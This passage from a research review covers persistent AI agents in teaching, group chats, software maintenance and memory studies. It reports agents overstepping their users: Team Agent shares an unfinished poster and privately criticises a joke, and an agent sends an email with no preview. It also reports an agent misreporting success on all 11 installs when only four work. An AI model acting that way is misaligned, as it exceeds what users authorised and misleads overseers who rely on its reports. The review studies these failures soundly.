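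The bill leaves out staff time. Updating the course materials took about an hour each time, two to four times a week, or 14 to 28 hours in total. At an assumed €40 an hour, that is €560 to €1,120, perhaps more than the entire computing cost. The six weeks of preparation before the launch would add to that. O'Regan and Kokaram plan to automate the weekly addition of slides and transcripts, which a persistent agent could do as a scheduled job.

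A persistent agent's costs would differ from those of the Dublin assistant. At OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-5.5, the tokens for each logged event in Alzahrani's environment would have cost about $0.18, roughly 50 times as much as one query to the assistant. Alzahrani's agent reread about 100,000 tokens per event, while the assistant used a cheaper model and read only a few passages and at most ten earlier exchanges.

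Students used the assistant mainly when an assessment was near. On the day of an open-book exam that allowed it, they sent 724 queries, 38% of the seven-week total. The average score on that exam was 52.5%, compared with 53.5% on an exam before the launch and 52.3% on a later one without access. O'Regan and Kokaram wanted to know whether the assistant would inflate scores, and it apparently didn't, though they had written the open-book exam so that the assistant couldn't answer it directly. These scores don't show whether the assistant improved learning, since the exams covered different material and there was no comparison group without the assistant.

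In a survey, students rated the assistant 4.22 out of 5 for supporting their learning, but only 2.78 on whether they would prefer it to a human tutor. In informal tests, ChatGPT's answers were often as good as the assistant's. The assistant had an advantage on questions that required information ChatGPT lacked, such as the date of the next quiz or recent changes to specialised software.

### Two randomised trials with opposite results

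Two large randomised trials from 2026 had conflicting results on whether students learn more with AI. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, tested a tutor built by the University of Maryland. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI tools. Both report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread.

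| | University of Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 | 7,200, of whom 4,768 were in the analysis of learning |
| Instructors | 30 | 42 |
| Subjects | Sciences, social sciences, humanities, education | Mainly applied science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
| Period | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Random choice | Which instructors received the tutor | Which classes started at once and which a term later |
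| AI | One assistant for all courses | 33 types of tool, often several in a class |
| Main outcome | Final course grades | Supervised exams |
| Effect on that outcome | −0.37 SD within the same course | +0.32 SD by student, +0.26 SD by class |
| Engagement | −0.90 SD in recorded online participation | No detectable change |

If scores follow a bell curve, the effect estimated in the Maryland trial would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The 0.32 SD effect estimated in the other trial would move the same student to about the 63rd.

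The Maryland tutor ran on GPT-4o inside the course website and used materials the instructor had selected. The researchers grouped identical or similar courses and randomly chose which instructors in each group would get the tutor. The −0.37 SD figure comes from comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.27 SD. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), another version of the paper, reports a loss of 0.29 SD with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, so the evidence for the broader sample is weaker. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

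The drop in grades is hard to attribute to the tutor because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that by the paper's own figures, only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If uptake was also 15% in the same-course comparison, and the tutor had no effect on students who never opened it, an overall drop of 0.37 SD would require users' grades to fall by an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is not believable for a tool that many tried only once.

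Bartanen, an education professor, therefore argues that the paper's main claims lack support. At the least, most of the difference must have another cause. Some instructors may have taught differently once they had the tutor, or it may have encouraged students to use other chatbots. The difference could also be chance, because with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in the tutor group could lower its average. Recorded participation also depends on how many quizzes and online discussions an instructor sets. Liu and colleagues do have some evidence that the tutor displaced other activity, because users more often said they asked their instructors fewer questions. But there were too few users to explain a fall of 0.90 SD across whole classes.

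The trial across 19 universities has a better measure of learning because students took the exams under supervision and without AI. Li and colleagues compared each class with earlier classes that the same instructor had taught in the same course. This comparison removes lasting differences between strict and lenient instructors, which the Maryland comparison relies on randomisation to even out. For example, if exam scores rose by 0.2 SD over earlier classes in the classes with AI and fell by 0.1 SD in the classes still waiting for it, the estimated effect would be 0.3 SD.

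The estimate is still imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.06 to 0.59 SD by student and from 0.02 to 0.51 SD by class, so the true effect could be very small. The analysis of learning leaves out 23 of the 67 class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term). Ten of the 23 had exams in which students could have used AI. Excluding those ten makes sense, but the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. Many of the instructors who designed the tools are co-authors, and they knew when their own classes had AI, but they had to choose their measures before learning which group they were in.

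### Why might the results differ?

Li and colleagues believe the difference came from the instructors, because they know their students and can keep improving a tool. The instructors' designs included simulated clients that questioned students' decisions, short pre-class quizzes that required explanations, and coaches that withheld the final answer. Every instructor had to submit a written proposal before random assignment, and instructors in both groups received technical support.

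Maryland's instructors could adapt their tutor too, but few did. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term using the mode that guides students towards an answer. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, 73.8% of student requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. So the important difference may be how much effort instructors put into the tool rather than who built it.

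It probably also matters whether the AI is part of the coursework or an optional extra. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, by the lead researcher of the Maryland trial. Teachers chose and assigned the problems, and about half of the 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two a week, a much higher rate of use than in Maryland. The regular users had better test scores than similar students, but this may be because they were more motivated.

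Other differences between the two university trials could also matter. Final grades can reflect participation and homework as well as knowledge, and the trial across 19 universities covered few subjects outside applied science and technology. That trial also didn't compare instructor-designed tools with a standard chatbot, so the case for the instructors' role depends on comparing separate studies. A direct test would randomly assign some classes a tutor designed by their instructor and others a standard one. According to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the University of Maryland is holding off on a wider release for now.

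For *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) read more than 75 studies from the wider literature, most of them randomised trials. In January 2026 he had found only a few good studies, which clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning, but by November he saw some cause for optimism.

Neither university trial tested a persistent autonomous agent. The Maryland tutor ran only when students opened it, and the instructors' tools were mostly chat tutors, simulations and course guides. The trials don't show whether an agent that recorded a student's mistakes in September and sent a practice problem in November would do better or worse than these tools.

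### Would students let an agent send an email?

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is the study closest to Alzahrani's set-up in software, but it differs the most in length. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, which had access to files, shell commands and a test email account. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and included five tasks with synthetic files, such as invented tuition statements and internship offers. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

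| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files are ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students named this as a concern, although most found the text adequate or good. One said the agent should have paused even after being told to send the message. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user has no serious complaint about the result but would not have authorised the action. A milder case occurred in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

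Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students care more about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than about how much is at stake. The file check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment, but it caused little concern. However, the agent only recommended a file and left the submission to the student. The two tasks therefore also differed in whether the agent advised or acted, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate these explanations.

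A course that uses a persistent agent should show students a draft before the agent sends anything from their computer. A 45-minute session is too short to show how students would feel after a term. No real professor received an email, so the regret might be stronger with a real account. It might also fade after 50 good messages, until students approved drafts without reading them.

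## How do teams and laboratories use an agent that stays in their chat?

In the Virginia Tech sessions, students objected when their agent sent an email without asking first. An agent in a group chat can also affect people who never gave it a task and may not have wanted it there. Researchers have studied group-chat agents in a technology company, university laboratories and among friends. The agents in all three settings stayed in the chat day and night, unlike the AI teammate in the student teams, which took part only in short weekly sessions.

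### A colleague with its own account

Team Agent had its own account at the company, so teams could give it access to chats, documents, code and bug reports as they would for a new colleague. People could mention it in a chat or message it privately. It could also act unprompted, for example by filing a bug report after people discussed a fault or scheduling a meeting the team seemed to need. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable.

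Each team had its own version of the agent with its own memory, and every member signed a consent form before the agent joined. An administrator chose which files it could open by default. Anyone could hide a message, document or bug report from the agent by tagging it #NoAgent. The agent could start private conversations only with people on a list the team controlled. The software also kept private conversations out of the text the model read in the group chat.

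Over five months, the teams and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, of which the agent wrote over 11,000. Spread evenly across 20 teams, the agent's turns would come to about five per team per working day. Qadri and colleagues don't report how many of the agent's turns were unprompted.

The interviewers joined the project after the deployment, so they had no record of how the teams worked before the agent arrived, and interviewees had to recall what they had expected of it. The interviews took place in June and July 2026 and averaged 45 minutes. Eleven of the 17 interviewees were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The interviewers asked for one occasion when the agent had helped and one when it had done harm, so even satisfied users had a reason to mention a problem.

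### What the teams used it for, and what it got wrong

People mainly gave the agent coordination work, such as summarising discussions, tracking changing project information and handling administrative tasks. In one team, a technical lead asked it for a good design document. It found one that a colleague had posted in the chat a month earlier and everyone had overlooked, and the lead approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

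Most of the trouble came from unwritten conventions. The agent treated every file as current, so it flagged differences between an old draft and a new one as errors. One morning, a group of developers found many such comments and lost working time to them. The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone mentioned that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished poster in the team's folder, though the poster's author didn't want anyone to see it yet.

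The agent sometimes mistook a lively debate for a conflict and offered to set up a meeting, which someone then had to decline even though neither colleague had asked for it. It also sent a private message criticising the tone of a sarcastic joke. Several people felt watched, and one interviewee felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid such messages.

A less obvious and possibly more serious problem is that the agent may lead colleagues to talk to each other less. One interviewee noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with it and stayed silent, even if the reply was useless. Another suspected that the team had used its chat less since the agent joined. Qadri and colleagues could have checked this in the message logs, but they relied on what people told them.

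Keeping private and group memory separate also had a drawback. A good programme manager can use what they hear in confidence to run a project without repeating it, but the agent couldn't, because it had no access in the group to anything it had learned in private. Teams that let it share one memory across several chats worried instead that something from a small leaders' channel would appear in a much larger one. Some people moved hiring discussions to chats without the agent. One interviewee pointed out that even the engineers sometimes misjudged what they could share widely, so a more flexible rule would be hard to write.

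### Why some people kept using it and others ignored it

People who felt they had chosen the agent were patient with it. One compared it to a puppy, not yet trustworthy but full of potential. A person who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" resented almost everything it did unprompted. The consent form evidently didn't give everyone a sense of choice, perhaps because refusing would have held up the whole team. One interviewee didn't remember anyone agreeing to private messages from the agent, although there was a list for that purpose.

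Early mistakes also led one person to distrust the agent and begin to ignore it. Other teams gave it small tasks where a mistake would do little damage, as they would with a new employee. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing agents to start with few freedoms and gain more as they prove reliable.

The advice is sensible, but nobody compared a gradual start with an immediate one. The interviews also can't show that a lack of choice caused the dislike, because people who came to dislike the agent may remember its arrival as more forced than it was. Good work on easy tasks may predict an agent's other work less well than it would a person's. One interviewee found the agent excellent at debugging and hopeless at social norms, a combination that is rare among human colleagues.

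### Can a model tell when to speak?

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the timing problem separately in *When Should AI Chime In?* In 35 group chats, 89 participants discussed research or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, they wrote factual messages that an AI could have usefully added, and marked the best moment and the acceptable range of moments for each one. The researchers then replayed the chats to 15 models, one message at a time, and each model had to decide when to post.

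The models posted at a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 19.0% of the time. They posted before any participant would have wanted the message in 46.4% of cases, and too late for every participant in 1.0%. When they could read the finished conversation first, they chose an ideal moment 57.8% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models nearly always justified posting by saying the message was relevant to the current topic, and they almost never considered waiting.

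People who hadn't taken part in the chats did only slightly better in the live version, sending 23.7% of messages at an ideal moment and 39.7% too early. So Team Agent's bad timing probably wasn't specific to its design. Its task was harder in one respect, because it also had to decide whether it had anything worth adding, while the models in the test were given a message that someone had already judged useful.

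Claude Tag, Anthropic's shared agent for the workplace chat program Slack, used to decide whether to respond by looking at each message on its own. It now also considers the wider conversation, its memory and any standing instructions, and it stops following a channel closely if it repeatedly finds nothing to add. *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these decisions improved by roughly 30%, but doesn't give the remaining error rate. Any member of a channel can switch off the automatic responses.

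### Turning chat answers into shared documents

In *CHOIR*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler system in four university laboratories for one month in the summer of 2025. The system, also called CHOIR, was a Slack chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. It used a laboratory's own documents, such as its handbook, to answer questions, and it helped keep those documents up to date. It had no general command-line access and responded only when someone messaged or mentioned it. It is relevant here because its memory belonged to a group and grew out of the group's conversations.

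Suppose a new student asks how to claim travel costs. CHOIR searches the documents and answers with references, or reports that the documents don't cover the question. The student can then pass the question to colleagues, anonymously if she likes. If a senior student replies with the procedure, anyone in the conversation can mention CHOIR, which drafts an addition to the handbook from the recent messages. The draft goes to the head of the laboratory, who can edit, approve or reject it. Once the head approves it, CHOIR can answer the next student who asks.

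The 22 participants asked 107 questions, and CHOIR could answer 45 of them (42%) from the documents. The other 62 indicated possible gaps in the documents. The heads updated the documents 38 times, but only 11 of those updates were made through CHOIR; for the rest, they edited the files directly. Six of the 11 came from the laboratory of a head who was also an author of the study. In the other three laboratories, CHOIR turned conversations into just five document updates in a month.

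Only three of the 18 students tried to propose an update, one of them to correct a wrong course code. Others feared that a mistake would stay in the documents and mislead everyone after them, even though the head's final approval was meant to guard against errors. Some thought their own experience was too specific to write down.

### Who asked in public?

In one software engineering laboratory, students asked all 14 of their questions in a public channel. The laboratory's members said they knew each other well and wanted others to see the answers. In the other three laboratories, students mostly asked in private because they didn't want to bother people or seem ignorant. Students used CHOIR's sharing feature for only 11 of their 95 questions, and shared six of those anonymously. One new doctoral student used the feature to ask when the first stipend would arrive.

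When students asked CHOIR questions privately, laboratory heads didn't know what the documentation was missing. Two heads wondered whether anyone was using CHOIR, though their students were asking it questions regularly. The head of the software engineering laboratory could see the gaps and made 19 of the 38 updates, all by direct editing. He had more to add than most because he had started with almost no documentation, but the head of an ergonomics laboratory had also started without any and made only one update. This contrast fits the idea that heads fill gaps they can see, but with only two laboratories, it could also reflect a difference between the two people.

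One student suggested a weekly summary of questions with the names removed. That would help, although the head of a five-person group could often guess who had asked.

The heads also used CHOIR to make announcements, which its designers hadn't expected. They did this by publicly asking it questions they could already answer. After updating a document, the software engineering head asked CHOIR the relevant question, partly to check its answer and partly to let students know that the answer was now available. The ergonomics head told new students to take a training course, then asked CHOIR how to complete it so that the instructions would appear in the channel.

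### An agent with a name and a phone number

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an OpenClaw agent that Borges built and added to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with about 15 to 20 of his friends and contacts. Liv had a human name, a portrait, its own phone number and a sarcastic manner modelled on Borges's. It remembered earlier conversations, booked restaurants and joined in the jokes.

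Over two months of use, some friends began to treat Liv as a member of the group. After an outage, one wrote to ask whether Liv was okay. Another was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Twelve people answered written questions, which Borges and Gill call structured interviews, and none called Liv just a tool without qualifying the statement. Three of the twelve later built their own agents.

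Borges and Gill attribute this to six features, including the name, the personality and the agent's presence in existing groups, and argue that they work independently of the model's abilities. They note that Borges had used ordinary chatbots for years, including one with the same model, without becoming attached to them. But Liv could also make phone calls, send reminders and complete purchases, which those chatbots could not. Because he added these abilities and the six features over the same few weeks, we can't tell from his experience which of them mattered.

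Borges was the builder, the main subject and the only person who coded the data, and he owned a business that sells similar agents. The respondents were people he knew who had stayed in the groups. Borges and Gill disclose all this and present the work as preliminary. It is good evidence that such attachments can form, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

Reactions to Team Agent were more divided. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a member of another insisted that teammates are human and the agent is not. A joking persona may suit friends chatting for fun better than colleagues trying to work.

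### Who controls the memory, and who answers for the agent?

| | Team Agent | CHOIR | Liv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of memory | Administrator sets default file access; members can hide items | Head approves changes; students can read the documents | Borges alone |
| Speaks unasked | Yes, in chats, documents and some private messages | No | Yes, in the groups |
| Who answers for it | Unsettled | Head approves the documents behind the answers | Borges, though the group can't tell what he requested |

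CHOIR's memory was the easiest to inspect because it was a set of documents that every member could open. Team Agent's users could limit what it read, but they could not easily see what it had learned. When one user asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but the user did not know where it had stored the instruction.

Liv's memory files were on a server that only Borges controlled. The baby's mother had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had explained to her that the system could store her messages and photos there. Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to its processing of everything in the chat. Their own first consent form had a similar gap. It covered the written questions but not the use of the chat messages, so they had to go back to everyone for permission. OpenAI avoided much of this problem in ChatGPT's group chats, which didn't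 use personal memory or save new memories. Those group chats are no longer an alternative, since OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* set 9 July 2026 as the start of their closure.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent acts unasked. If Liv proposed a restaurant, the group couldn't tell whether Borges had just requested it, had left a standing instruction or had known nothing about it. Borges and Gill therefore want the people affected to be able to see a record of what prompted each action. With Team Agent, the difficulty was that too many people gave it instructions. One interviewee compared it to an intern who takes orders from nine people, and Qadri and colleagues conclude that organisations need to decide who is responsible for its actions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Claude Tag logs everything it does and who requested each task, and administrators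 can read the log. But unprompted work has no requester, so a team would still have to agree in advance on who is responsible for it.

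## How are persistent agents used in software and operations, and does their memory help?

The agents in group chats mostly posted messages, filed bug reports and arranged meetings. In software maintenance, a persistent agent can change a program that people depend on, sometimes without human approval. Software is also a good place to test whether memory helps, because researchers can break a program the same way twice and time both repairs.

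### Agents that maintain a live codebase

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes the author's work on KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. Anderson, a researcher at IBM, began building the dashboard alone in December 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At first, his agents proposed changes and he approved them. In April 2026 he built Hive, whose agents find problems, repair them and merge the repairs into the main version of the code.

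Hive has five agent roles: scanner, reviewer, architect, outreach and supervisor. Each agent works in its own session and rereads a file of rules every time it starts. The agents share a ledger where each one claims a task before starting it, so that two don't fix the same bug. The ledger also serves as memory. If a session crashes, the next one can see which tasks are open, which agent claimed them and what is finished.

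### Two ways to wake an agent

Before Hive, the agents kept their own timers:

1. The agent started a session and read its instructions.
2. It set up a repeating job inside that session, for example every 15 minutes.
3. Each time the job fired, the agent looked for work and did it.
4. It then waited for the next firing.

Every step depended on the session continuing to run. Some sessions stopped to request permission while nobody was awake to answer. Others ended when they reached a usage limit, and in others the context window filled up and the agent lost its instructions. These failures went undetected because the timer was part of the session that had stopped, and no separate program checked for failures or restarted the session. A stuck agent also looks much like one with no work to do. Anderson would wake up to find that all his agents had been idle for hours.

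Hive moves the timer out of the agent:

1. Every five minutes, the computer's operating system starts an ordinary program called the governor.
2. The governor counts the open issues (reported problems and requests) and the unmerged changes, then sets the pace for each role.
3. When an agent is due, Hive types a work order into its session.
4. The agent rereads its rules, claims the task, does it and goes back to waiting.
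5. Other programs check every ten seconds for crashed sessions and every 20 minutes for agents that show no sign of life. They restart those agents, and after several failed restarts they alert a person.

When more than 20 items are waiting, the scanner and reviewer start every ten minutes, and the architect and outreach agents pause. When two or fewer are waiting, the scanner starts every half hour and the reviewer every hour, which leaves capacity for the architect and outreach agents to run.

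Hive can run agents either way, but Anderson uses the outside timer for all of them and reports that it ended the silent stops, though he gives no count of stops under either design. The reasoning is still convincing, and OpenClaw also keeps its scheduler outside the model, in the gateway. An outside timer can ensure that an agent starts but not that it does anything useful, so Hive also counts failed repairs. After three failures on the same issue, it skips the issue and notifies the operator.

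### What Hive achieved in its first week

In its first week, Hive maintained six code repositories. It closed at least 36 issues and merged at least 20 changes, with a median repair time of about 20 minutes. None of the changes caused an incident in the live software. These figures come from Anderson, who built Hive and wrote the paper with help from Claude.

A week without an incident is weak evidence of safety. If one in ten automated changes caused an incident, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 changes. Earlier human work on the tests, which by then covered 91% of the code, probably also contributed much to the good record. Anderson once spent three days repairing a test that passed only 85% of the time, because an unreliable test randomly blocks good changes and lets bad ones through.

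He also credits Hive with a jump in output in April, when the project merged 81 changes a day, up from 40 in March. This doesn't fit his own figures. Hive had run for about a week, and its 20 or so changes are about 1% of the roughly 2,100 that the project merged in the first 26 days of April. Closed issues rose even faster, from 32 to 150 a day, but automated checks opened some of them, so the count also rises when the software checks for faults more thoroughly.

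### How much freedom do deployed agents have?

Most agents in commercial use had far less freedom than Hive's, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production*, published that December, collected 306 survey responses and 20 interviews between April and November. Its main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in use or on trial. In 68% of these, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 47% it took fewer than five, according to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*. In 74%, people were the main check on quality. The interviewed teams often kept their agents simple, giving up some capability to make them more reliable. The researchers found respondents largely through their own networks and at events for agent developers, so the percentages don't describe companies in general.

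*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Full autonomy still appears to be rare. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven of the companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as code review, and one had several agents working together. None used agents that monitor and repair software on their own. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a company's case study of its own software work, people intervened an average of 2.9 times per request.

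The newest survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), covered 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. An agent that has to ask before every command may therefore have more freedom in practice than its settings suggest. How much autonomy people granted depended more on the person than on the type of work. These studies asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much freedom agents have gained since 2025.

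### Does memory help an agent repair faults?

Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington ran the most direct test of memory in this kind of work. (The second author is Thomas Anderson, not Hive's builder.) *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* describes their agent, which keeps Kubernetes applications running and learns from each repair. After a repair, the agent writes a playbook, similar to a skill file, that explains how to recognise and fix that type of fault. It also writes a detector, a short script that checks the running application for signs of the fault and points to the right playbook. Detectors run without the language model, so monitoring uses no tokens until a detector finds a fault.

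Suppose a service fails because a settings file is missing. The first time, the agent has to think of possible causes and test them one by one. It then writes a detector that searches for any service that refers to a missing settings file. When the same fault occurs in another service, the detector identifies the service and the file, and the agent confirms the diagnosis before making repairs.

The researchers introduced faults into four applications, sometimes several faults at once. These included wrong settings, resource limits and broken connections. They ran the same sequence of 200 incidents with each of four kinds of memory, always using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

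| Memory | Found the cause | Repaired the fault | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Full records of past incidents, selected by similarity | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Full records, selected by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

With playbooks and detectors, the agent solved only about five more incidents than with no memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Full records made the agent perform worse. Incidents with similar symptoms often had different causes, so similarity search returned misleading records. When the agent chose the records itself, it tended to settle on the first plausible one, and it spent more time reading as the number of records grew.

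In a second test, Li and colleagues let the agent learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory and gave it 60 new incidents. Half involved known types of fault with different details, and the other half involved types new to the agent.

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults: median time | 282 seconds | 584 seconds |
| Known faults: median tokens | 2.2 million | 5.4 million |
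| Known faults: solved | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| New faults: median tokens | 17.7% more than without memory | |
| New faults: solved | 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Memory halved the time the agent needed for known faults, but the agent didn't solve more of them. One reason is that many incidents combined several faults, and the agent sometimes repaired only some of them, with or without memory. On new faults, the detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in 9 of the 30 incidents. The agent checked and rejected them, which used extra tokens but didn't make the repairs noticeably slower.

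Whether memory saves tokens overall depends on how often faults recur. If new and known faults need about the same number of tokens without memory, memory adds roughly one million tokens (17.7%) for a new fault and saves 3.2 million for a known one. Memory would then save tokens overall if more than about 23% of incidents were repeats, not counting the tokens used to write it.

An earlier post by the same team, *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), reported a 38% shorter time to repair. But the agent's memory came from a previous run over the same benchmark, so it may have included notes on the faults being tested. The frozen-memory result is more convincing because the details of the faults were new. Both tests used faults that the researchers had introduced themselves, so neither shows how the agent would handle a company's real failures.

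The project also offers some evidence for separating agent roles, as Hive does. When a single agent had to install 11 applications from source code, it reported success every time, but only four of the applications worked. When a second agent judged the results, all 11 worked, but this used about three and a half times as many tokens.

### What did Springdrift's single agent record?

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on live use, but without a comparison. One agent worked with one operator over 23 days, 19 of them active, through web chat, email and scheduled jobs. It used 10.8 million tokens and made 3,797 tool calls, of which 3.6% failed. The runtime recovered from 714 model timeouts without anyone stepping in.

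After each cycle of work, the system writes a note on what happened and saves the problem, solution and outcome as a case for later use. Of the 494 notes, 383 (77.5%) recorded a success, 97 a partial success and 14 a failure. The system reported these outcomes itself, so they are not an independent measure of its success rate.

In one example, the agent answered an email by referring to that morning's web chat, although nobody had told it that the two were connected. It couldn't have done this without shared memory. But Brady selected the example as an illustration and never ran the system with parts of its memory switched off, so the deployment can't show how much the memory improved the work.

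Springdrift also limits the agent's autonomous work, by default to 20 cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. Once the agent reaches either limit, the runtime skips scheduled jobs until the hour has passed. This protects the operator from an agent that gets stuck in a loop overnight, but the limits are generous. A full day at the token limit would use 12 million tokens, more than the agent used in the entire deployment.

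The runtime halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days to allow for information going out of date. Age is only a rough guide to whether a fact is still true, because a password can change the next day while a date of birth never does. The deployment was too short to test the rule properly, since even a fact stored on the first day would have kept about 59% of its original confidence by the end.

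### Did people ask for more as the memory grew?

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected smart glasses to OpenClaw so that an agent could see what the wearer saw and act on spoken requests. Four of the researchers used the glasses in daily life, for 5 to 19 active days each, and made 555 requests. In the first days they mostly asked about things like the weather, the news and products. Later they more often asked for help that drew on personal data, such as a pre-meeting briefing that combined their calendar, email and lab notes. The researchers suggest that use adds to the agent's memory and that a larger memory encourages more use.

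As the memory grew, the users also added skills and connections to other services, and they were learning what the agent could do. One of them imported years of Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote records, which made the memory much larger without any use of the glasses. A calendar connection could explain some of the new requests even if the agent had remembered nothing. The change in requests also shows what people wanted from the agent, not whether its answers improved.

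### How stored notes can do harm

A note can become wrong without anyone editing it. *The Long Game* gives the example of a note that a service crashes without a certain setting. If a programmer later changes the service so that it no longer needs the setting, the agent may waste time on a cause that no longer exists, or put the unnecessary setting back.

An agent may trust such a note even when better evidence is available. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), small language models scored at least 98% on a set of tasks without memory. When given an outdated note, they sometimes followed it even though a reliable tool had the correct answer, and making the note look newer increased the harm for the larger models. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models may be more careful. Agents can also fail to use good notes. In 55 episodes from *When Does Memory Help?*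 (2026), the agent could see the correct value but acted on it in only 30.

Repeatedly rewriting memory can also make it less useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve, and had it write down general lessons. It could still solve all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, but when it revised them after every puzzle, it could solve only 10 after ten rounds. The revisions had dropped useful details and added rules that were too general.

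Newer models that managed their own memory also improved at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of test puzzles without memory and reached 58% with it, but had fallen to 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, below its score without memory.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records, but full records made the agent in Li and colleagues' experiment perform worse. This may be because the puzzle records in Zhang's study were short and came with correct solutions, while the incident records in Li's were long and the agent had to work out which ones were relevant. Li's agent also compared each playbook with the running application before acting on it, a safeguard that the puzzle lessons lacked. It is probably best for a persistent agent to keep the original records on disk and load short notes that it can check.

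### Separating the agent's memory from the user's practice

The frozen-memory test could isolate the effect of memory because no human user was learning at the same time. In ordinary use, users become more skilled as the agent's files grow. Liu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in a laboratory study in which 12 people each tried three versions of the system. The researchers varied the order of the versions and gave people different receipts, papers and books each time, so practice affected all three versions about equally.

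A researcher could test whether memory helps by switching off the stored files for a random half of the tasks, as Alzahrani could do with the teaching guides. The researcher would also have to restore the original files after every task, so that notes from one task don't affect the next.

One bias would remain. An experienced user may write requests like "make the usual table", which only work if the agent remembers the table. With empty files these requests fail, so memory looks more valuable than it would be to someone who had never relied on it. Testing new users as well would show how large this effect is. The minutes per task in this table are invented:

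| | Empty memory | Two months of memory |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 40 | 34 |
| Experienced user | 28 | 20 |

In this example, the time falls from 40 minutes to 20 over two months. The agent's memory accounts for only 6 to 8 minutes of that drop, and the user's practice accounts for the rest. Researchers who followed only one person might attribute the whole drop to memory. Teams and laboratories could most easily test the two effects separately, because new members already join projects with files that other people have built up.

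## What do the logs of large platforms show about everyday use?

The logs of large platforms cover thousands or millions of users, far more than most of the studies so far. Researchers can use them to learn who starts the work, how long agents run and what people ask them to do. Most of the figures come from companies that sell agents, and some describe those companies' own staff, who are very different from ordinary users.

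### Who starts the work?

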